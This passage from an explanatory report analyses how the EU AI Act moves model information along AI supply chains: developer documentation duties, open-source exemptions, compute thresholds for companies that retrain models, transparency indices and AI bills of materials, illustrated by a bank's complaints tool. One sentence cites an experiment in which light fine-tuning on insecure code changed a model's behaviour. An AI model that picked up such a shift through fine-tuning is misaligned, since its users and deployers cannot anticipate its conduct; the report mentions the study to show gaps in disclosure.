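Test results belong in the technical file, which only the authorities can request, and are not on the list of what developers must tell downstream companies. A developer could hardly explain a model's limitations without mentioning results, so a vendor can reasonably ask for some, but the Act also lets developers protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

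The annex mentions versions of related software but not of the model itself. The Commission's guidelines treat a model and all its developer's later updates as a single model, and the developer must keep that model's documents up to date. But Article 53 does not require the developer to alert companies that have an older copy of the documents, so the vendor of the bank's complaints tool would have to keep checking for updates.

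### Free and open-source models

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical file or inform companies downstream, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary of training data. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

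To qualify for the exception, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission expects the usage information to cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it. A vendor can therefore find online much of the information that Annex XII requires, but the developer has no duty to answer the vendor's questions.

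Many open-weight models may not qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission accepts licences that require users to credit the developer, but not ones that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, might qualify because the clause added to its licence only requires large companies to display the model's name. Kimi K3 probably does not, because larger hosting companies have to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If so, Moonshot must give the Annex XII information to companies that build K3 into products for the EU, even though anyone can download the weights.

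### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), provides a standard form for meeting the documentation duties. Developers enter the model's name and versions and, for a modified model, the models it came from. Signatories also publish a contact address and promise to answer a downstream company's request for necessary further information, normally within 14 days.

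*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission expects to send them more questions.

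The Code will remain voluntary. The Commission had the power to make it generally valid across the EU, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power in July. The regulation also notes that following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies.

### Suppliers to high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan. A tool that only sorts complaints and drafts replies would not normally count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the maker of a high-risk system and each supplier of its parts must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply.

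The July amendment added AI models to the list of parts and introduced fines for breaking the rule. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April that negotiators were planning such changes. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights. It is hard to see how the rule would work for a downloaded model, since the developer does not know who has it and so cannot sign an agreement with them.

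Article 25 also covers companies that put an existing product to a new use. If the bank began using its complaints tool to help decide who gets a loan, the bank would become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. The vendor would then have to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing. This would give the bank a right to much better information than it has now. The vendor can avoid these obligations by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

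### Dates and enforcement

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed most of them by 16 months.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate those developers and fine them |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers of models released before August 2025 must comply |
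| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, begin for uses such as hiring and lending |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules begin for high-risk systems in regulated products |

A vendor that still uses a model from 2024 may have to wait until August 2027 for the information the Act requires the model's developer to share. A recent update probably doesn't shorten the wait, because the Commission treats the updated model as the same model.

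Developers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first two sets of formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set concerned the information that developers owe companies downstream under Annex XII, so it is not yet clear how strictly the AI Office will enforce that requirement.

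A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office if the developer withholds information. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a separate channel for these complaints. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but a vendor that needs the documents before a product launch is unlikely to get them this way in time.

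### When a company that retrains a model takes on the developer's duties

A company that retrains somebody else's model may become the provider of the new version, with a developer's duties. The Act doesn't specify how much retraining that takes. An earlier Commission draft, which PYMNTS quoted, called it "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications". The final guidelines require a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and use training compute (the number of operations) as an indicator:

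compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

Cursor's public statement provides the numbers for an example. As Çelebi reported, the company put the base model's share of Composer 2's total compute at about a quarter. If *B* is the compute used for the base and *T* is the compute Cursor added, then

*B* / (*B* + *T*) = ¼, so *T* = 3*B*

Cursor's own training was therefore about nine times the threshold of *B*/3. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained further still, it was about 17 times. In general, a company exceeds the threshold when the base accounts for less than three-quarters of the total.

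Cursor may not have counted compute as the Commission does. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into attempting tasks, and it is unclear how much of that counts. But even if the Commission excluded 85% of Cursor's training compute, the rest would exceed the threshold. Under the guidelines, Cursor is very probably the provider of Composer 2 in the EU. It would have to document its own changes and publish a summary of the data it added, but not document Kimi K2.5 again.

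Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near the threshold. Suppose the hosting service behind the complaints tool trained its model three times over on 200,000 letters of 500 tokens each, which makes 300 million tokens. If the base model had learned from 15 trillion tokens, the ratio of compute would be roughly

300 million / 15 trillion = 0.002%

The hosting service would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens, nearly 17,000 times as many, to reach one third.

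If it could not find out or estimate the compute used to train the base model, it would instead apply a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the base model has systemic risk. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion weights on these letters would take 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about 1/600 of the lower threshold.

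Even light fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code showed. A company that sold a model changed this way would probably have no duty under Article 53 to tell anyone.

### Reasons for the compute test, and objections to it

The Commission wanted a threshold that companies could apply easily, and most can estimate their own compute. Training above the threshold usually involves a lot of new data, which raises new copyright questions, and the original developer cannot be expected to foresee the effects. The threshold is a fraction of the original compute because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. A much lower threshold would impose a developer's paperwork on many small companies that make minor changes.

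But the guidelines themselves call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A deployer wants to know what the training changed, but compute only measures how much training a company did. A behavioural test, such as running the same few thousand questions on the model before and after training, would measure the change more directly. It would be harder to standardise, though, and companies could train their models to pass it.

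The test can also miss changes that build up along a chain. If three companies retrained a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, none would pass the threshold, though together they would add 90%. When customers fine-tune through a developer's API, the developer keeps control of the weights. The guidelines treat that control as an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so the customer may not count as the modifier.

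The European Commission could still treat a company below the threshold as a provider, because the guidelines call the one-third figure only "indicative". This looks unlikely, because in its *General FAQ* the Commission presents the figure as the dividing line and expects companies to cross it only in exceptional circumstances. It acknowledges that few modifications currently do so, but expects the number to grow.

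The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has to write full documentation, but it should not also determine who has to disclose a modification, since a hosting service would need only two sentences to name the base model and say that it had retrained it.

### Who receives the information

| Party | What it can get under the Act |
|---|---|
| Company that builds the model into an AI system | The Annex XII information |
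| Maker of a high-risk system | The same, plus help from its suppliers under Article 25 |
| AI Office and national authorities | The technical file, including test results, on request |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Instructions for use from the system's maker |
| Other deployers, insurers and lenders | Published material, such as the summary of training data |

The right to the Annex XII information doesn't depend on a contract with the developer. A vendor that rents a model through a cloud platform can ask the developer directly, because the developer remains the provider even when another company hosts its model.

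That helps only if the vendor knows whose model it is. The vendor of the complaints tool knows its main model only as "complaints-v3". The hosting service did far too little training to become the model's provider, so Article 53 does not require it to describe the fine-tuning or name the base model. The base model's developer may also be exempt if its licence is open enough.

The vendor knows the name of the commercial model it pays for as a fallback and can ask that model's developer for the documents. They would describe the genuine model but would not show whether the API relay uses it. The vendor could also take on a legal risk. If a developer supplies a model only outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds it into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider. A vendor that reached such a model through a relay would have to provide documents that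 it had no means of writing.

The bank only uses the tool, so it has no right to the Annex XII information. A company whose programmers use Composer 2 is in the same position, even if Cursor is the model's provider. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that another rule requires chatbots to identify themselves as automated. They don't have to name the model.

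A vendor might try to get more information on the bank's behalf, for instance to complete the bank's register of technology suppliers. The European Commission's *Recital 101* gives some support for this by explaining that companies need to understand models to meet their obligations "under this or other regulations". But recitals only help to interpret a law, and Article 53 itself mentions only obligations under the AI Act.

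For high-risk systems, the main uncertainty is whether an intermediary has to obtain information from its own suppliers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) finds Article 25 "largely silent" on this, since it mentions only agreements between the system's maker and its suppliers. The maker cannot sign an agreement with a company it does not know about. Schnurr therefore recommends passing information through existing contracts, with each company asking its own supplier.

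Schnurr would limit the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the maker concerning the high-risk system, and would generally let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. This would protect a web-search service, for example, from duties it could not have anticipated. But the maker would have no legal claim against an intermediary two steps away and would depend on every contract in between. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support for the project from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. All three could benefit from a narrow duty, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the recommendations.

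Schnurr's proposals for what suppliers might share go well beyond Annex XII and include the conditions under which performance deteriorates, access to logs, and serious incidents in other products that use the same component. Incident reports would be especially useful to an insurer because they could reveal a fault that several clients share. But Schnurr argues that suppliers should have to answer only requests tied to a specific duty under the Act, so they would not have to answer a request made only to price an insurance policy.

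An insurer cannot get the documents from the authorities either, because the Act requires the authorities to keep the information confidential. The insurer can ask the vendor for a copy, but the developer may have supplied the documents under a confidentiality agreement. In that case, the vendor could still confirm which model they cover and when it last checked them. If the vendor has no documents, the insurer should ask whether the model is exempt or the vendor doesn't know which model it is using.

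## Transparency reports and AI bills of materials

A vendor can describe its model even when the law doesn't require it to. According to a well-known economic argument, good sellers will do this because buyers assume the worst of a seller that stays silent. The argument depends on conditions that AI supply chains rarely meet.

### Why good sellers may stay silent

Suppose three API relays look the same from outside, but their services are worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay the average, 60. If proof of quality is free, the best relay provides it and charges 90. Buyers then know that the other two are worth 45 on average, so the middle relay proves its quality and charges 60. Only the worst relay has nothing to gain from proof, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is worth 30. Economists call this process unravelling.

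Now suppose proof, such as regular independent audits or attestation, costs 25. The best relay still discloses, because it keeps 90 − 25 = 65, which is more than the pooled price of 60. The middle relay stays silent, because it would keep only 35 after paying for proof but can charge 45 by staying silent alongside the worst. Buyers then pay both 45 without knowing which is worth 60 and which is worth 30. If proof cost more than 30, even the best relay could do better by staying silent.

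Unravelling can also fail when proof is free, if some sellers have none to offer. Suppose each relay has a 50% chance of lacking evidence, for example because its own supplier won't name the model. The silent group now includes good relays that have nothing to show, so the average worth of a silent relay is

(½ × 90 + ½ × 60 + 1 × 30) / (½ + ½ + 1) = 52.5

A relay operator that knows its service is the worst can charge 52.5 for it, though it is worth 30, because customers can't tell it from the others. The vendor of the complaints tool, which may not know what its suppliers run, is in a similar position.

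Disclosure can also burden a company far more than an audit would. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that data licences may forbid it, that training methods may be trade secrets, and that a voluntary statement may expose a company to liability. Buyers may also disagree about what counts as good, as the dispute over Cursor's Chinese base model showed.

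### What model developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed the flagship models of 13 developers on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover how the developer built the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven developers wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Developers could then contest the results.

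The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers published little about who depends on them. They earned 25% of the available points on usage data, and six of the 13 developers earned none. No developer gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

Even a perfect score would help an insurer only slightly. The indicators cover only the five largest outside products built on the model and its five largest business users, so a medium-sized bank would never appear. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, reported that they lacked data from deployers. The Index gives credit for naming whoever holds the missing information, so a developer can score well on usage without knowing who its users are.

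The results on testing fit the economic argument quite well. Twelve developers published tests of what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could increase a developer's exposure to lawsuits.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare. The researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter, left only nine unchanged, and assessed a different group of companies. A better sign of declining openness is that only 30% of the developers they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Among those that refused, one said its team was too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer.

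Public information can also be hard to find. The researchers compiled the six reports themselves and also ran an AI agent on the same task. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators on average, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on eight. A bank's purchasing department would probably overlook as much as these specialists did.

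The scores measure what developers publish, not whether it is accurate, and they describe models that were current in May 2025. The Index also covers only developers. Relays, hosting services and small fine-tuning companies, where the bank's information gets lost, publish no comparable reports.

### What an AI bill of materials records

A transparency report covers one developer's model, while a bill of materials lists everything in a product. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturing. Software companies adopted it to list the packages in a program, and an AI bill of materials adds models and data. AI bills of materials are machine-readable, so a customer can search thousands of them for a faulty component in seconds.

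The two main formats for software bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) notes that Microsoft uses SPDX for all the software bills of materials it generates, and describes CycloneDX as the more security-focused of the two. Both formats now have fields for AI, according to *AIBoMGen* (2026).

The AI section of SPDX 3.0 has fields for a model's type, intended application, limitations and training. According to SPDX's *informationAboutTraining*, the training field can describe fine-tuning and give test scores. But these fields are optional. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require only two licence statements for each AI component, so a file can satisfy them without naming the base model. In January, SPDX (2026) released a draft of version 3.1 for testing. The draft adds a section on online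 services, which covers intermediate providers and hosting and could suit relays well.

Government guidance is more demanding, though it is voluntary. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published 50 minimum elements in seven groups:

| Group | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when and with what tool; the author's digital signature |
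| System | 9 | The product's name, maker, version, components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, maker, lineage, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, security contacts and known flaws |
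| Performance | 2 | Resistance to attack; uptime, speed and similar measures |

The most valuable entry for an insurer is lineage, which names the base model that a company fine-tuned. A hash of the weights shows whether two companies run exactly the same file, but not whether their files are related, because even slight fine-tuning or compression produces a different hash. An insurer that wanted to count the base models its clients share would therefore need each record to give the base model's identifier in a standard form.

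### A record for the complaints tool

The vendor of the bank's complaints tool could complete part of such a record today. This shortened version uses the G7 elements, and "unknown" marks what the vendor could not fill in:

| Element | Vendor's entry |
|---|---|
| System name and version | Complaints tool, 4.2 |
| System producer | The vendor |
| Intended application area | Sorting bank customers' complaints and drafting replies |
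| System data flow | Bank → vendor's gateway → hosting service; as a fallback, gateway → API relay → unknown |
| Main model: name | complaints-v3 (hosting service's label) |
| Main model: producer | Hosting service; original developer unknown |
| Main model: version and last update | Unknown |
| Main model: lineage | Unknown |
| Main model: hash of the weights | Unknown |
| Main model: licence and training data | Unknown |
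| Fallback model: name | The commercial model ordered; model delivered unknown |
| Fallback model: version and hash | Unknown |

The hosting service could fill most of the gaps for the main model from its own files, because it knows which model it downloaded, under what licence, and how it modified that model. Only the relay's operator could complete the entries for the fallback.

The blanks are useful because a bank that received this record would learn that a relay exists and that the vendor can't say which model it calls. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners abroad, asks SBOM authors to state whether they don't know a missing fact or are withholding it. This distinction would make it harder for a bad relay to pass as one that doesn't know, as in the example above. A relay could still falsely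 write "unknown", but its customer would then have a signed misstatement to rely on in a dispute.

Even a complete record would leave out things that risk carriers want to know. None of the 50 elements specifically covers accuracy or general safety tests, although the model's description should mention known weaknesses. The G7 group considered including how much the system decides on its own, which matters a great deal to underwriters, but left it out partly because countries may regulate it differently. The record also doesn't show what the bank would have to stop doing if the tool failed.

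### How long the full list can be

The short record above omits ordinary software, which accounts for most of a real list. To estimate its size, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together cover building and running an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers. They included only projects whose use in real products they could confirm from a primary source. They then traced each project's declared dependencies and the dependencies of those.

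The 48 projects directly declared 4,664 packages, and the full dependency chain contained 11,508. The projects had 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they pulled in added another 309 million. A company that chose these projects would also be trusting nearly four times as much code from packages it did not choose.

A single product would probably use only some of the 48 projects, so its list could be much shorter. But the count is also incomplete, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace indirect dependencies for C and C++ components or include software that a program needs only when it runs, such as graphics drivers.

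A program can check 11,508 entries, which would be impossible by hand. CISA now expects lists to include indirect dependencies, whereas the 2021 version required only top-level ones. With such a list, a company could have found LiteLLM inside another package within minutes of the March attack. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a faulty component doesn't affect them if it isn't on the list. For the complaints tool, that conclusion would hold only for software that the vendor runs itself, because the vendor's list doesn't include the hosting service's packages.

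Cesarano and Monperrus identify four gaps that a longer list would not close:

- **Verification.** Training the same model twice produces different weights, so nobody can repeat the training to check that a model came from the process its maker describes.
- **Versions.** Parts of an AI product depend on each other in ways that no file declares, so replacing one can spoil another without any error message.
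- **Observation.** When quality falls, the product keeps running and the usual monitoring of speed and errors looks normal.
- **Tracing.** A model can have several parents, and existing records describe each model separately without connecting them across companies.

The last gap matters most for accumulation risk. An insurer could collect a perfect record from each of four vendors and still miss that all four products derive from the same model three steps up the supply chain, unless each supplier's record linked to the next.

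### When a hosted model changes

CISA asks for a new record with every new version of the software, which works well when the vendor changes its own program. But the hosting service can replace the model behind "complaints-v3" without the vendor changing any code, so nothing prompts the vendor to update its record. If three suppliers each changed something every four months, there would be nine changes a year, and an accurate record would be out of date after about six weeks on average.

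Companies can freeze an ordinary software package by keeping a copy, but they can't do this with a model on someone else's servers. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that customers would have to negotiate fixed versions with the provider. Developers' own publications help only a little. All 13 developers in the Transparency Index published a change log, but at least six published no rules for numbering and retiring versions. A developer's log also doesn't cover changes that a hosting service later makes to the model.

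Sending a complete new record after each change could overwhelm both sides, as CISA acknowledges. A short, dated notice would be more practical. One from the hosting service might contain:

- the time of the change: 14 April, 09:00 UTC;
- what changed: a new base model under the same label, complaints-v3;
- how long the old version remains available: until 14 May;
- test results before and after: 475 of 500 letters sorted correctly, then 465.

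The record describes the product at one moment, and the notices show how it has changed over time. If customers began to receive odd replies on 15 April, the bank would know where to look first. An insurer that had priced a performance guarantee on the old version would know the date from which its price might be wrong. The bank would also have a month to test the new model on its own letters before losing the old one.

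Change notices can't always identify the cause of a problem. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a product that gets worse during two weeks in which its owner changes the search index, a safety filter and the model's instructions. Dated notices of these changes would leave three possible causes. Choosing between them would require a log of the versions that produced each answer, and they report that mainstream serving software doesn't keep one.

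If suppliers sent a notice for every minor fix, customers would soon stop reading them. A reasonable contract might require immediate notice of a new base model, further training, compression or a change of supplier, and a monthly list of all other changes. Every contract along the chain has to include this duty, because the hosting service may not know that the bank exists.

### Public, confidential and aggregated reporting

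A complete record is useful to an attacker as well as to a customer, so the choice of who receives it matters.

| Form of reporting | What customers learn | What insurers learn | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Every listed supplier, before they buy | Which clients share a supplier, if they know each client's vendors | Which companies run a component with a known flaw |
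| Confidential record for customers | Their own vendor's suppliers | The same, if the client may pass it on | Nothing, unless they steal it |
| Confidential filing with a central body | Little, unless the body sends warnings | Only what the body chooses to release | Nothing, unless they breach the body, which would then expose everyone |
| Aggregated figures | How common a supplier is | How concentrated the market is, but not their own portfolio | Which supplier would give access to the most companies |

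The danger of public records depends on the kind of attack. The group that poisoned LiteLLM did not need to know who used it, because the victims installed the malicious version themselves. A published list would be more useful to someone trying to break into a particular bank. The exact version of the gateway software would help that attacker much more than the name of the base model.

Vendors could therefore publish the names of their base models and main suppliers, and give exact software versions only to customers. CISA allows such restrictions as long as authorised customers can still share the data with each other and load it into their security tools. Eight of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index have already disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues believe that this much detail does little or no harm.

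Some vendors will refuse to name a base model publicly. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that confirm one fact about a model's origin and reveal nothing else. For example, an independent body could give each base model a code, which vendors could report instead of the name. An insurer would see that 300 clients shared code 7F2 without learning which model it was. The body would have to generate the codes with a secret key, because a simple hash of the model's name could be identified by hashing the names of well-known models. It would also have to warn the insurer about problems with 7F2, since the insurer could not connect the code to news reports.

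### How many companies keep such records, and how accurate they are

Adoption of AI bills of materials is still low. *AIBoMGen* attributes this to limited awareness, a shortage of mature tools and the manual work of keeping records current. It cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials, which are older and simpler. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may increase adoption for ordinary software because it requires manufacturers of digital products to produce a software bill of materials, but no such law requires the G7's AI elements.

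Direct evidence on the accuracy of AI bills of materials is scarce. The closest substitute is the often incomplete information that people enter when they upload models to Hugging Face. Ajibode and colleagues predicted the missing entries and found that fine-tuning, the change a deployer most needs to know about, was heavily under-reported. Many uploaders are hobbyists with no customers, so commercial vendors may well document their models better, but a vendor that builds on one of these uploaded models starts with the same information missing.

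Checks on the file itself catch few of these problems. A digital signature can't show whether the file's contents are accurate. For software that a customer installs, CISA suggests scanning the program for components missing from the list. But the bank can't scan a model on the hosting service's computers, so it would have to rely on an independent auditor.

Large buyers could encourage disclosure by paying less for unproven services. In the relay example, the middle relay stayed silent because buyers would pay 45 for an unproven service. If they would pay only 30, it would do better to prove its quality and keep 35. Only the worst relay would then stay silent, and buyers would be right to suspect it. The Transparency Index offers some support for this, since the four developers that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask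 more questions. An insurer could apply the same pressure by pricing every client with an "unknown" base model as if they all shared one model. In the earlier example, that price was about three times the price for clients spread across four models.
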